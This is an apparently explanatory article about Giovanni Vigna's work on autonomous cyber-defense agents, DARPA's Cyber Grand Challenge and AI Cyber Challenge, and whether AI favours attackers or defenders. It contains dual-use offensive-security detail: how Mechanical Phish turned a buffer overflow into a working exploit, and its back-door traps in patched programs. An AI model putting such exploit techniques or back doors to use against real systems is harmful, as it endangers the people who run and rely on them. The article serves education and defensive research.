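# Giovanni Vigna on autonomous AI agents and the balance between attack and defense in cybersecurity

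## Who Vigna is and why he wants cyber defense automated

Giovanni Vigna is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), who studies how people break into computers and builds software to stop them. Since 2023 he has directed the ACTION Institute, a federally funded research group that develops AI agents for cyber defense. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and tools. Since about 2023 most such programs have run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and code and can write, reason and use other software. Vigna wants agents to take over much of the work that human security analysts do now. Whether that would leave defenders better off depends partly on how much the same technology helps attackers. Security researchers use the term "offense-defense balance"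 for whether a technology makes attacking easier relative to defending, or the reverse.

Vigna has not published a full statement of his position in one place. The closest is *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a short report for the US National Academies that he wrote with Nadya Bliss and Paul England. Most other evidence of his views comes from interviews, talks and announcements, where people speak loosely and to a particular audience, so the date and setting of each remark matter.

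Vigna's background is as much in attack as in defense. According to his UC Santa Barbara biography, he earned his doctorate at the Politecnico di Milano and works on software flaws, malware (malicious software), the underground economy and voting security, among other things. He founded Shellphish, a hacking team that has entered the capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacker conference more often than any other group. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, teams find and exploit flaws that the organizers have planted, and in some formats they also defend their own systems. Vigna also runs a CTF, the iCTF, which began inside UCSB in 2001 and opened to other sites in 2003, according to the slides for the ACTION Institute's *The 2026 iCTF Competition* (2026). All of this knowledge is dual-use, because the skill of finding flaws is useful both for fixing systems and for breaking into them.

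He also builds and sells defensive technology. In 2011 he founded the anti-malware company Lastline with Engin Kirda and Christopher Kruegel. VMware bought Lastline in June 2020, Broadcom bought VMware in November 2023, and Vigna has since led a threat prevention group at Broadcom. When he argues that defenders need more automation, he is also arguing for the kind of products his employer sells. Companies support his academic work too. IBM pays for part of the ACTION Institute, and the AI company Anthropic sponsored the 2026 iCTF. These ties are a reason to look for support beyond his word, but not to dismiss the argument, which people without such ties also make.

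### The goalkeeper

Vigna starts his argument for automating cyber defense by comparing the defender to a soccer goalkeeper, who has to stop every shot, while the attacker has to score only once. He made the comparison on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, in an episode that its producer, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, announced on April 1, 2026.

Some arithmetic (not Vigna's) shows why this is worse than it sounds. Suppose a company has 100 possible ways in, counting servers, employee accounts and pieces of outside software, and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping out a determined attacker, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent, so the attacker will probably get in even though each one is well defended. With 500 ways in, the chance that all of them hold is below 1 percent. Real defenses do not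 fail independently, since one stolen administrator password can give access to many systems at once, but a larger system is still harder to secure even if each part is defended equally well.

Vigna was already comparing cyber defense to goalkeeping when the institute opened in 2023, and he drew two different lessons from the comparison. He told Sonia Fernandez, who wrote the university's launch article, that a goalkeeper watches the other team's tactics and decides where to concentrate. "You cannot cover everything 100% all of the time," he said, but hints about the coming attack let a defender shift attention to the right place. He told a local television station, in KEYT's *UC Santa Barbara to lead the way in AI-powered cybersecurity*, that AI tools would be like having several goalkeepers, programs that move around a network, communicate with each other and with people, and watch all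 the angles. The first lesson is that AI can help defenders make better guesses because complete coverage is impossible, while the second comes close to promising that coverage. They are compatible, but the first is the safer claim, because extra goalkeepers help only if they stop shots that a single goalkeeper would have missed.

In a well-known reply to this image, Richard Bejtlich, a veteran of intrusion detection, pointed out in 2009 that once an intruder is inside, the defender needs to spot only one sign of the intruder's presence to begin a response. *Defender's Advantage* cites both this reply and a 2023 observation by David Bianco, another security professional, that attackers have to get everything right throughout an attack and usually know the target's network imperfectly. Each step therefore adds to the attacker's risk of detection. If an intrusion takes nine steps and each has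 an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed, the whole intrusion goes unnoticed only about 13 percent of the time.

The goalkeeper comparison fits the break-in much better than what comes after it. Serious attacks continue long after the break-in, and during that time the defender's records contain signs of the attack that nobody reads in time. This is a labor problem, and the rest of Vigna's argument applies to it.

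### Speed and scale

In June 2023, Vigna told the public radio station KCBX that the main problem in reacting to attacks is the need for speed and scale, which only automation can supply "because humans are not fast enough" (*UCSB awarded $5.3 million to spearhead AI and cybersecurity research*).

The fuller version appeared that fall in UC Santa Barbara's engineering magazine, *Convergence Issue 32* (2023). Hospitals, banks and government agencies run security operations centers, where analysts assess risks, watch for intrusions, work out who is behind them and direct the recovery. Attacks and networks are both growing in number and complexity, and there are not enough people to watch everything, make sense of it and act in time. The work therefore needs automation, but Vigna added that "it has to be smart automation, and that means AI."

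The argument depends most on that last step, which is also the least defended. Plenty of security automation needs little intelligence. A firewall, for example, applies fixed rules very quickly. Vigna told KCBX that he wants more because a defender has to work out what an event is, why it is happening and what it means for this organization. If an employee's account logs in at three in the morning from another continent, a fixed rule can flag the login. An analyst who knows that the employee flew to Singapore yesterday can dismiss it, while one who knows that the employee badged into the office an hour ago will investigate. The ACTION Institute adds that existing AI tools mostly automate single tasks or watch one part of a system, so a person still has to combine their results. If that is right, faster versions of the same tools would only give that person more results to combine.

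In 2026, Gary McGraw, host of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, asked Vigna what had changed since their previous interview in 2011, which covered work that included taking over a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Vigna said the problem in 2011 was scale, which he explained with the goalkeeper comparison, and that it was now "largely addressed by automation and autonomous systems."

This remark supports only limited conclusions, because he offered no figures and covered fifteen years of change in a sentence or two. Three months later, the National Academies report he co-wrote described defenders as already facing adversaries who were faster, more adaptive and more economical than they were. The two statements can both be true if machines can now handle the volume of work, such as reading code or sifting logs, but most organizations have not yet put them to use. If this inference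 is right, the labor shortage has a technical remedy, but the asymmetry between goalkeeper and striker remains.

### The ACTION Institute

The institute is Vigna's attempt to build the smart kind of automation. Its name stands for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation. In May 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) chose UCSB to lead it, with $20 million in funding over five years, including $5.3 million for UCSB. It began with eleven universities and now has twelve. The goal stated in the NSF proposal was to turn a "human-driven and human-paced security process" into an autonomous one driven by agents, though Vigna has said he wants a human in the loop for decisions that could do harm.

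The agents are to cover the whole course of an attack. Some assess a system for weaknesses beforehand, some detect intrusions, some attribute them to a culprit, and some plan the response and the recovery. Underneath sits what the researchers call an AI stack, a set of shared tools on which anyone can build such agents. The ACTION Institute divides the stack into four research problems:

- **Learning and reasoning with domain knowledge.** An agent has to keep learning as the network changes, and to draw logical conclusions from what it observes as well as matching patterns in past data.
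- **Human-agent interaction.** People supply knowledge that the agents lack, and the system has to decide which tasks go to whom.
- **Multi-agent collaboration.** Agents have to work together even when an adversary is trying to mislead some of them.
- **Strategic gaming and tactical planning.** Here the researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent will do, to model attackers and, where possible, to deceive them.

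To show why collaboration between agents is hard, Vigna gave the UC Santa Barbara magazine the example of an agent at UCSB that detects a worrying pattern and needs to warn an agent at another campus or at a bank. The exchange is easy if one person has programmed both agents. Otherwise, they need a common way to describe what they have detected, and the warning must be useful without disclosing, for example, that a particular person visited a particular website. In 2023 Vigna said that no autonomous agent could yet communicate with others in this way.

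In 2023 Vigna told KCBX that the reasoning he wanted would take more than large language models (LLMs). On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026, he compared building with LLMs to designing a car around an engine whose power doubles every six months. He also described one way they already help. They can read an online forum and pull out an internet address that someone mentions, which a defender can then match with the address that a piece of malware contacts for instructions. Earlier tools could make little use of such chatter. He still thought that making these connections required a shared representation of knowledge, which was part of the 2023 plan, and he still described agents that pool their work as a future goal.

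### The attack on New Esperanza

The proposal to the NSF included a fictional attack on a city called New Esperanza, which gets its water from the Great Aqueduct and its electricity from the Las Palomas power plant. A smart-city system built partly on open-source software, which anyone may inspect and contribute to, connects the two. The UC Santa Barbara magazine describes how attackers aligned with a hostile state paralyze the city, and mentions several "fail points" where suspicious activity went undetected. Readers can match those points to the institute's agents with a little inference.

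The attackers first study their targets and identify the open-source software the city uses. Little of this would show up on the city's network. Then they use false identities to contribute a component with a hidden flaw to the software project. An agent that assesses vulnerabilities could have examined the component before the city installed it. Next, the attackers use credentials from underground forums to enter the aqueduct's virtual private network, the encrypted channel through which staff connect from outside. An agent that reads such forums might have found the credentials first, and a detection agent might have noticed that the login did not fit the account owner's habits. The attackers then move between connected systems, exploit a flaw to gain administrator rights on the main server, and plant a wiper, which is malware that destroys data. Finally, they stop the power plant, which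 leaves the smart-city system out of control, and trigger the wiper to block the water.

Each early step of an attack has an innocent explanation, since people contribute code to open-source projects every day and sometimes log in from odd places. *Enhancing Network Security and Intelligent Agent Development in a Cyber Range*, a poster by Munn, Feng, Vigna and colleagues, illustrates the remedy with a short log file in which a suspicious login, password probing and access to data appear among lines of normal activity. Each event might be harmless alone, and the agent's job is to recognize that together they form an attack. The poster also lists false positives and alert fatigue among the difficulties, and scale makes both worse. If a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events, a network that logs a million such events a day will produce a thousand false alarms daily, adding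 to the work of the analysts whom automation was supposed to relieve.

The institute has since built a version of the city in Amazon's cloud to test its agents. In *Globally Accessible Test Environment (GATE) Attacks and Defense Agents*, Yeke, Ozmen and colleagues staged a nine-step attack there that differs in detail from the one in the proposal. A victim downloads a malicious file from a fake website. The attacker steals the plant's schematics, reaches the operators' control screen and changes the settings of a small industrial computer that runs the equipment, and the simulated power plant explodes. The attacker then moves on to the aqueduct and makes a water tank overflow.

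Two agents defended the plant. One, called SAIN, enforces limits on each variable in the plant based on what the plant is doing at that moment. It detected and mitigated the attack on the plant, then notified a second agent, ATLAS, which reconstructed the attacker's steps. This is a small working example of the cooperation Vigna described in 2023. But the researchers wrote the attack themselves, so the demonstration gives little evidence of how the agents would do against an opponent who knew about them. SAIN also monitors the machinery, so its limits matter only after the attacker has fooled the victim, taken the schematics and reached the controls.

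### The same speed for attackers

The argument from speed and scale applies to attackers too. They also have too few skilled people, too many possible targets and too little time, and software relieves those shortages just as well. The institute's researchers said so from the start. João Hespanha, a control theorist at UCSB who helps lead the institute, warned in the UC Santa Barbara magazine in 2023 that its tools would have to work against attackers who also use automation and AI. He said that anyone building a defensive agent therefore has to think through how an opposing agent will respond, or the protection may create a new vulnerability. For instance, an agent that locks every account after a few suspicious logins gives an attacker an easy way to lock the engineers out of the power plant.

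Vigna's premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than his image of several goalkeepers suggests. If attackers automate, defenders who rely on human analysts alone will fall behind, which is a strong reason to automate. But the premises don't show that automating will put defenders ahead, because attackers may use several agents too.

That would require automation to help defenders more than attackers. The defender's most promising advantage is that, as Bianco points out, attackers usually have imperfect knowledge of the network. A defender can give its agents the full inventory of machines, the staff directory and years of logs, while an intruder's agents have to discover such things as they go and risk being noticed. The institute's emphasis on domain knowledge makes most sense as a bet on this advantage. But a defender's agent that makes a mistake may take down the system it protects,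 whereas an attacker's agent that fails can often just try again. In 2023, Vigna gave the example of a computer losing its internet connection because an agent made the wrong decision. His answer was to involve a person in such decisions, which brings back some of the delay he wants automation to remove.

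## What two contests between autonomous systems taught him

Much of Vigna's evidence that machines can defend software comes from two contests run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Entrants built cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), which find and patch software flaws, and sometimes exploit them, without human help. Shellphish reached the final of both, in 2016 and 2025. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026, Vigna said that one "superstar hacker" can win an ordinary capture-the-flag contest for a team, but a contest without people shows what the software can do. The first final took place before LLMs arrived and the second after, which makes it easier to see what LLMs added.

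### Mechanical Phish

The final of the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Seven systems played for almost ten hours in front of 5,000 people. Each received the same programs as machine code, without the source code that people write, and had to find flaws in them, attack its opponents' copies and patch its own. According to DARPA (2016), the event proved that "machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible."

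Shellphish's entry was called Mechanical Phish. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an article in the hacker magazine Phrack, explains that the system searched for flaws with two techniques that compensate for each other's weaknesses. Fuzzing runs a program repeatedly on mutated inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. It is fast, but it gets stuck at checks such as passwords, which random changes will almost never satisfy. Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns, collects the conditions that the program imposes along a given path, and uses a solver to find an input that meets them. This gets past the password check, but the number of paths can double at every branch, so thirty branches can mean a billion paths. The team's tool, Driller, let the fuzzer explore, then used symbolic execution only on the fuzzer's most interesting inputs to find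 a way into code that the fuzzer had not reached.

The next step was to turn a crash into an attack. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), a magazine paper that Vigna co-wrote, gives the example of a program that sets aside 20 bytes for a user's name but never checks the name's length. This is a memory bug, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not. Just after those 20 bytes, the program stores the address of the code it should run next. When the fuzzer sends a longer name, the extra bytes overwrite the address and the program crashes. The Mechanical Phish system traced the crash symbolically and found that bytes 21 to 24 of the input controlled the address. It then used the solver to produce a working exploit, an input whose first 20 bytes were the attacker's code and whose next four were the location of that code.

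Patching required less insight. Mechanical Phish hardened the whole program rather than repairing the particular flaw, for example by encrypting stored return addresses so that an attacker could not usefully overwrite them. It also added traps for its rivals. One froze a common tool for analyzing programs, and another was a back door that Shellphish could use if an opponent copied the patched program. The traps made sense in a game, but a hospital would not want them in its software.

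### Third place and the price of patching

Mechanical Phish came third and earned $750,000. It scored 254,452 points, against 270,042 for the winner, Mayhem. By several measures, Mechanical Phish was the best system. It exploited 15 of the 82 programs, while the next best system exploited 11. It captured the most flags and lost flags on only 12 programs, the fewest of any team.

It lost because of when it patched. In each round, a team's score for a program started with the program's availability, from 0 to 100. That number was doubled if no opponent had exploited the program, then multiplied by a bonus for attacking others. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, which reduced that round's score to zero. Leaving the attack bonus aside, a team that patched a program nobody was exploiting lost 200 points, then gained back 100 in each later round in which the patch blocked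 an exploit. The patch therefore raised the team's total score only if it blocked exploits in more than two rounds.

Shellphish expected opponents to exploit about 70 percent of the programs, so it patched nearly everything. In fact, no team lost flags on more than 18. Team Shellphish later recalculated the score under other strategies:

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch nearly everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
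| Patch only after launching its own exploit | 271,506 | 1st |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

The team called these alternative histories a "fantasy," since every finalist could find a better plan in hindsight. But Mayhem's win suggests the same conclusion, because the system broke down around the middle of the game and stopped finding new exploits. Shellphish's patches also caused more problems than expected. Earlier tests had suggested that under 2 percent of them would break a program or slow it too much, but in the final the system had to withdraw 17 of 78.

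This failure is useful to someone who wants to automate defense because it shows that an automated defender has to judge whether a repair is worth the disruption, a separate skill from finding the flaw or writing the fix. The exact penalty for patching was specific to the game, though. A program might stay in play for only ten rounds, whereas real software stays in use for years, so one interruption is usually much easier to justify outside the contest.

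The team's other lesson was about engineering. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15, partly because a stray line of code had switched off its work on programs with several parts. About a dozen people had built the system in roughly three months. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues described a "deep divide" between the state of the art and robust software, which they attributed to research labs getting credit for prototypes that work only well enough to test an idea.

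### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), ran from 2023 to 2025 and gave the systems access to LLMs. The fullest account is *SoK*, a systematic study by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) of the contest's database and all seven finalists' code. Their group includes members of the winning team, so their judgments of its rivals may be biased.

In the final, the systems worked unattended for about 143 hours on 53 challenge projects drawn from real open-source software in C and Java. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in LLM credit. The organizers planted most of the flaws, writing new ones modeled on historical flaws so that an LLM could not reproduce the answers from its training data. A system earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a patch, and these values fell by half over the time allowed.

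This contest was much closer than the CGC to the job Vigna wants machines to do for defenders. Unlike in the CGC, the systems did not attack one another, and they earned no points for turning a crash into a working exploit.

### One flaw's path through ARTIPHISHELL

Shellphish's new system, ARTIPHISHELL, had more than sixty AI agents, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025). Zhang and colleagues count 53 components, probably because they divide the system differently. A hypothetical bug can show how the parts fit together. A library for reading spreadsheets uses a length written in the file without checking it and, if that length is too large, writes past the end of a block of memory.

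A fuzzer alone might never find this flaw, because random changes seldom produce a valid spreadsheet and the library rejects everything else. ARTIPHISHELL addressed this with a component called Grammar Guy. *AIxCC finals* (2025), in which the rival finalist Trail of Bits compared the teams using interviews they had given, describes how it worked. An LLM wrote a grammar, a set of rules for well-formed input, and revised it based on which parts of the code the fuzzer had not yet reached. Meanwhile, code scanners and LLMs flagged suspicious places in the code, a weighted vote ranked them, and an LLM agent tried to write inputs that would trigger the most likely flaws.

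Once an input crashed the library, the system began triage by grouping crashes that looked alike, since one flaw can cause hundreds of them. It then had to find the cause, which may be far from the crash. In the spreadsheet library, the program might fail only when another function later reads the damaged memory. An LLM agent looked for the cause, while a separate component without an LLM ranked the possible causes using scanner reports, crash records and fuzzing data.

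Two kinds of patcher then proposed fixes. One was an agent that could explore the code over many steps, and the other made a single request to an LLM with context selected by conventional program analysis. To test each patch from both, ARTIPHISHELL rebuilt the library with it, replayed up to 20 of the crashing inputs, ran the project's own tests, asked an LLM whether the patch addressed the real cause, and fuzzed the result for five minutes.

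Vigna described part of this process on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast as a contest within the system. One agent wrote a patch, another tried to break it, and if it succeeded, the first wrote a better one. Suppose the block of memory holds 500 items and the original crash came from a file claiming 5,000. A careless patch might reject any length above 1,000. That would stop the original crash, but the attacking agent could crash the library again with a length of 600. The next patch would have to check the real size of the block. The five minutes of fuzzing were probably part of this loop, though Vigna did not say so.

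The loop puts attacking skill to good use in defense, but it can catch only incomplete patches. Zhang and colleagues tested two other patching agents, both running on a model from early 2025, on the contest's flaws. When people reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check, they found that 38 percent of one agent's and 46 percent of the other's were still wrong. Some were incomplete, so an attacker might have exposed them. Others stopped the attack but harmed the program. For instance, one fix for an image library produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. An agent that only tries to cause another crash does not check for such errors. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, a follow-up by the winning team, Team Atlanta, reports steady progress by newer agents, but the team still relied on manual review to identify patches that passed the tests without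 fixing the flaw.

ARTIPHISHELL was also cautious about submitting patches. It never submitted one without an input that proved the flaw existed, and it waited at least an hour to see whether a single patch could cover several crashes. On a six-hour task, that wait reduced a patch's value by about 8 percent. All 11 of its patches that counted toward accuracy were correct. In 2016, Mechanical Phish had patched nearly everything, though the team may have changed its approach simply because the rules were different.

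### The results and what they cost

Andrew Carney reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the seven finalists together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 and patched 15, taking about two hours per patch. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues instead count 63 planted flaws in the 48 scored projects, and 25 real flaws, of which the systems patched 12.

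Shellphish finished fifth of seven with 135.9 points, far behind Team Atlanta's 392.8. Zhang and colleagues credit ARTIPHISHELL with the broadest range of techniques in the contest but call it "over-engineered at the expense of reliability," because it missed flaws that basic methods could handle. The systems that came second and third had worse trouble, and both stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system applying standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The technology had changed a great deal in nine years, but reliability still decided much of the result.

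An ordinary fuzzer, given good conditions, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 others, a result that Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to LLMs' ability to understand code. LLMs may have supplied crucial ideas, but ARTIPHISHELL spent only about $2,900 of its $50,000 LLM credit, compared with about $55,000 on computing to run the rest of the system.

Carney put the contest's cost at about $152 per successful task, where a task could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on a scanner's warning, or a bundle of linked findings. The ACTION AI Institute's account of the final wrongly presents $152 as the average cost of finding and patching one vulnerability. The finalists spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes, so that count must include many duplicates. One system produced more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw.

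Shellphish's own spending is a better guide to the price. It spent about $58,000 to produce 11 accurate patches, or roughly $5,300 per patch, including the cost of searching code where it found nothing. This may still be cheaper than human experts, but it is about 35 times the institute's figure. The same page quotes Vigna as promising security "at a fraction of current costs" and announces a startup to sell the technology. According to Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder*, the startup's chief executive, who worked on the contest system, is betting $1.5 million on it.

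### A faster engine

What Vigna said about LLMs changed over these years. In 2023 he told KCBX that they were not enough for the reasoning he wanted. In June 2025, as the team submitted ARTIPHISHELL, he called it "representative of how much AI has changed the way we attack difficult problems." By 2026 he compared the difficulty to designing a car that would still work as its engine doubled in power every six months.

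Vigna probably shifted his emphasis rather than simply changing his mind. His 2023 remark was about interpreting events on a network, whereas ARTIPHISHELL looks for flaws in source code, where a crash is a clear sign of success. The system also combines LLMs with fuzzers, scanners and tests, rather than relying on LLMs alone. In 2023 he stressed what LLMs lacked, and by 2026 he expected them to improve so fast that designers had to plan for it. If he is even roughly right about the pace, the results of August 2025 are already a poor guide to what such systems can do.

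Vigna also thinks the skill of hacking has shifted to understanding one's tools, including both the LLM and the programs it can call. When Gary McGraw asked him on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast whether great hackers now design the machine that finds the flaws, he largely agreed. He said an LLM becomes useless with 55 tools but is very effective with the right three. This fits the criticism that ARTIPHISHELL, with its many components, was too complicated, though Vigna did not make that connection himself. He also agreed that a salesperson could not simply take over, because people who understand security more deeply have a better chance of finding the right combination of agents and tools.

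His own student contest, the 2026 iCTF, complicates that last point. An unattended agent entered by Anthropic, one of the sponsors, won the undergraduate division. An AI that Vigna did not name solved one challenge in 58 seconds. The organizers began looking for problems that people could solve but that would be very hard for AI, and Claude, Anthropic's model, still solved one of Vigna's own in two hours. These results come from Vigna's recollection, and he gave no details of the agent's design or budget, or of how much AI the students used. Anthropic's engineers may have done the skilled work of composing the agent beforehand. Even so, they could build their expertise into the agent once and then let it compete without them, which suggests that far fewer people may need that expertise than Vigna's answer implies.

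### From contests to live networks

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compared the CGC to DARPA's first contest for self-driving cars, held in the desert. They wrote that those cars would have struggled in a city, and that the CGC's systems would struggle just as much with real software. For the contest, DARPA had built an operating system that offered programs only seven basic services, while Linux has more than 300. Team Shellphish called its own system, Mechanical Phish, "a glorified research prototype."

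AIxCC was more realistic, with real projects of up to 4.9 million lines of code. But the organizers still supplied the tools for building each project and the small programs a fuzzer uses to feed it inputs. A flaw also counted as proven only if it caused visible misbehavior, such as a crash. That rule suits memory bugs better than logic bugs, which are flaws in what a program is designed to do.

Neither contest involved a working organization. In the institute's fictional attack on New Esperanza, a system like ARTIPHISHELL might have found the hidden flaw in the open-source component, but it would not have noticed an intruder logging in with stolen credentials. The 45 minutes per patch also don't include the work of hospital or power plant staff, who must then test the new version and find a safe time to install it. The CGC did penalize teams for downtime, but AIxCC did not.

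The contests provide even less evidence about whether automation favors attackers or defenders. In the CGC, every team started with the same programs, so no defender had private knowledge of its own network, which may be a real defender's best advantage. AIxCC had no attackers, but its systems still had to produce inputs that made software fail. Such an input helps a defender test a patch, but it also helps an attacker start developing an exploit. In 2016, Mechanical Phish was already turning some crashes into working exploits by itself.

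## Whether AI agents favor attackers or defenders

Vigna's clearest answer is that AI will probably help attackers more in the near term, and that defenders may gain the advantage later if they invest enough. He gave it in the June 2026 National Academies report he wrote with Bliss and England. The three take full responsibility for the report, whereas many National Academies reports present a committee's views. Their outside reviewers did not have to endorse the conclusions, and the report makes no formal recommendations. The forecast is therefore Vigna's own as well as his coauthors', though the joint text doesn't show any points he would have put differently.

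In the news release *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), Galvin quotes Vigna as saying that AI "may shift the advantage to the defenders," given investment and collaboration. The report's concluding remarks make the same point in nearly the same words, so the quotation doesn't distinguish his own view from the report's.

The statements Vigna has made on his own are mostly about how much machines can do. At the RSA security conference in San Francisco in 2016, he called fully automated hacking systems "the final frontier," according to Techworm's *Engineers develop artificially intelligent hackers*. Matteo Wong later interviewed him for the Atlantic article "Chatbots Are Becoming Really, Really Good Criminals." The ACTION Institute's summary of the article quotes a passage about an arms race in which AI tools find flaws and help patch them, and hackers then use the tools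 to find flaws in the patches. The passage is in Wong's words, so it is not evidence of what Vigna thinks.

### Why attackers may gain first

In the National Academies report, Vigna and his co-authors base their near-term forecast on how much of each side's work AI can speed up. Attackers study a target, look for flaws, write exploits and deceive people, all without needing anyone's permission. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything.

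Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker needs 20 days to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender needs 2 days to write a patch and 18 to test it, get approval and install it everywhere. If AI makes all of the attacker's work ten times faster but only the patch writing on the defender's side, the attacker needs 2 days and the defender still needs a little over 18. Both sides originally needed the same amount of time, but the defender now needs about 16 days more than the attacker.

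*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine advantages that attackers have. One is that they need to succeed only once, which is the point of Vigna's goalkeeper comparison. Two others, that defense requires reliability and involves more bureaucracy, better explain the 16 days.

AI also reduces the skill an attack requires. Bliss pointed out in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that launching a sophisticated attack once took a fairly sophisticated attacker. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 found AI was adding speed and scale to attacks without replacing known methods. If so, existing defenses remain useful, but defenders have less time to apply them.

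For the longer term, the National Academies report describes AI that would constantly test an organization's systems, patch flaws, watch for intruders and plan responses, using one up-to-date picture of the network. This would build on the defender's advantage of knowing its own network. The report also proposes "digital twins," detailed simulations of critical systems. A power company could try a patch on a simulated plant before touching the real one, which might cut several days from the 18 days.

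But finding a flaw in a hospital server does not give anyone permission to restart it, so the fix may be delayed. To reduce such delays, the authors look to investment, regulation and better incentives. They compare the present to the early internet, when security lagged until major break-ins led to safer programming practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance. Their optimism depends on institutions at least as much as on AI. They think restricting access to the best models could give defenders more time, but not much, because such models spread.

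The forecast has no dates, and the authors acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends. Almost any run of bad years could therefore count as the near term. A testable version might predict when defenders will need less time to install a fix on most affected machines than attackers need to exploit a new flaw.

The National Academies report nevertheless concludes that acting, by which it means adopting AI defenses, is "the only viable path." That advice can be right even if the optimistic forecast is wrong, since defenders who refuse AI could fall further behind. It also suits companies that sell such defenses. The authors declared no competing interests, although Vigna's biography in the report lists his job at Broadcom.

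### Other views of the balance

In October 2025, Adkins, Evron and Schneier argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that attackers already had the advantage, and that AI agents could tip the balance completely their way unless new kinds of AI defense emerged. They wrote that an agent is useful if it beats human hackers in speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if it isn't better overall. They also thought attackers might search for new flaws during a break-in instead of months beforehand. An intruder who came across an unfamiliar program could have an agent look for a flaw in it on the spot, which would weaken the defender's advantage of knowing the network.

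Adkins and colleagues were less certain about the outcome than this sounds. They said they did not know how much AI would improve each side's technology, and they expected it to help researchers who look for flaws on behalf of defenders. One of their examples supports both sides, because it shows AI using an attacker's skill to find flaws that were then reported to defenders. In June 2025, the AI company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, where researchers report flaws to companies for rewards, after submitting more than a thousand flaws.

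Mikko Hypponen, a Finnish security researcher, thought in 2025 that defenders were ahead. He and Adkins's group could both have been right, since he was describing the current situation and they were describing a danger. In March 2026, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, three well-known figures in the security industry, told Otto in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. According to OODA Loop's *Wiz's AI hacker hunter*, executives at Wiz, a security company that Google owns, think AI is starting to reverse the attackers' old advantage, though Wiz, like Broadcom, sells defensive products.

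Lohn (2025) comes closest to Vigna's view in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn thinks AI could help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Two sets of figures give some idea of whether they are keeping up.

### Writing a patch and getting it adopted

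In the AIxCC final in August 2025, the systems patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, or 80 percent. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12 percent.

These percentages measure different things. In the contest, a patch counted if a machine had written it and it passed the organizers' checks, and no maintainer had to accept it. The contest flaws were chosen so that a machine could demonstrate them, which probably made them easier to patch. The flaws in Anthropic's figure were not planted for a contest, and fixing them generally depends on people who have other work to do. That figure may also be too low, because it includes only patches the company knew about, and some flaws may have been disclosed shortly before the count.

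Even so, the difficulty of writing patches probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If machines could write acceptable patches for only a quarter of the disclosed flaws, that would be about 1,270 patches, twice the 629 that Anthropic knew of. Part of the difference may be that some flaws were disclosed only recently, but much of the rest probably comes from the time maintainers need to read a report, confirm the flaw, check a fix and release it. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* also describes repairs lagging behind as AI models speed up discovery. Even the figure of 629 may overstate the progress, because a patch protects only those who install it.

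The contest systems, which wrote patches in 45 minutes, therefore sped up the part of defense that was already easiest to speed up. If a maintainer takes two months to review a fix, writing it a week sooner doesn't help much. Automated systems could still shorten the review by supplying each patch with a test, an input that triggers the flaw, and a clear explanation. The patches also need to be accurate, since maintainers who receive many bad ones may stop reading them. ARTIPHISHELL was cautious about what it submitted, which lost it a few points in the contest but would be useful here.

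Delays in fixing flaws have also become more dangerous. AFCEA, an association for military communications and security professionals, reports that attackers with AI now exploit previously unknown flaws within days or weeks instead of months. A patch can help attackers, because they can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Anyone who has not installed the patch then becomes easier to attack.

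### Publishing tools that can attack

After the 2016 final, Shellphish published the code of Mechanical Phish, including the part that turned crashes into exploits. Other researchers and criminals could then study the system and reuse its components. The immediate danger was small because the complete system was built for DARPA's simplified operating system, and nobody could have used it against a real target such as a bank without modifying it.

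A similar decision is harder now. ARTIPHISHELL, whose code is also public, works on real open-source software, and much of its reasoning comes from an LLM that users can replace with a newer one. Vigna's comparison with an engine that doubles in power every six months implies, though he did not draw this conclusion himself, that a published tool may become far more capable without further work by the people who released it. They therefore can't judge the risk only by what the tool does on the day of release.

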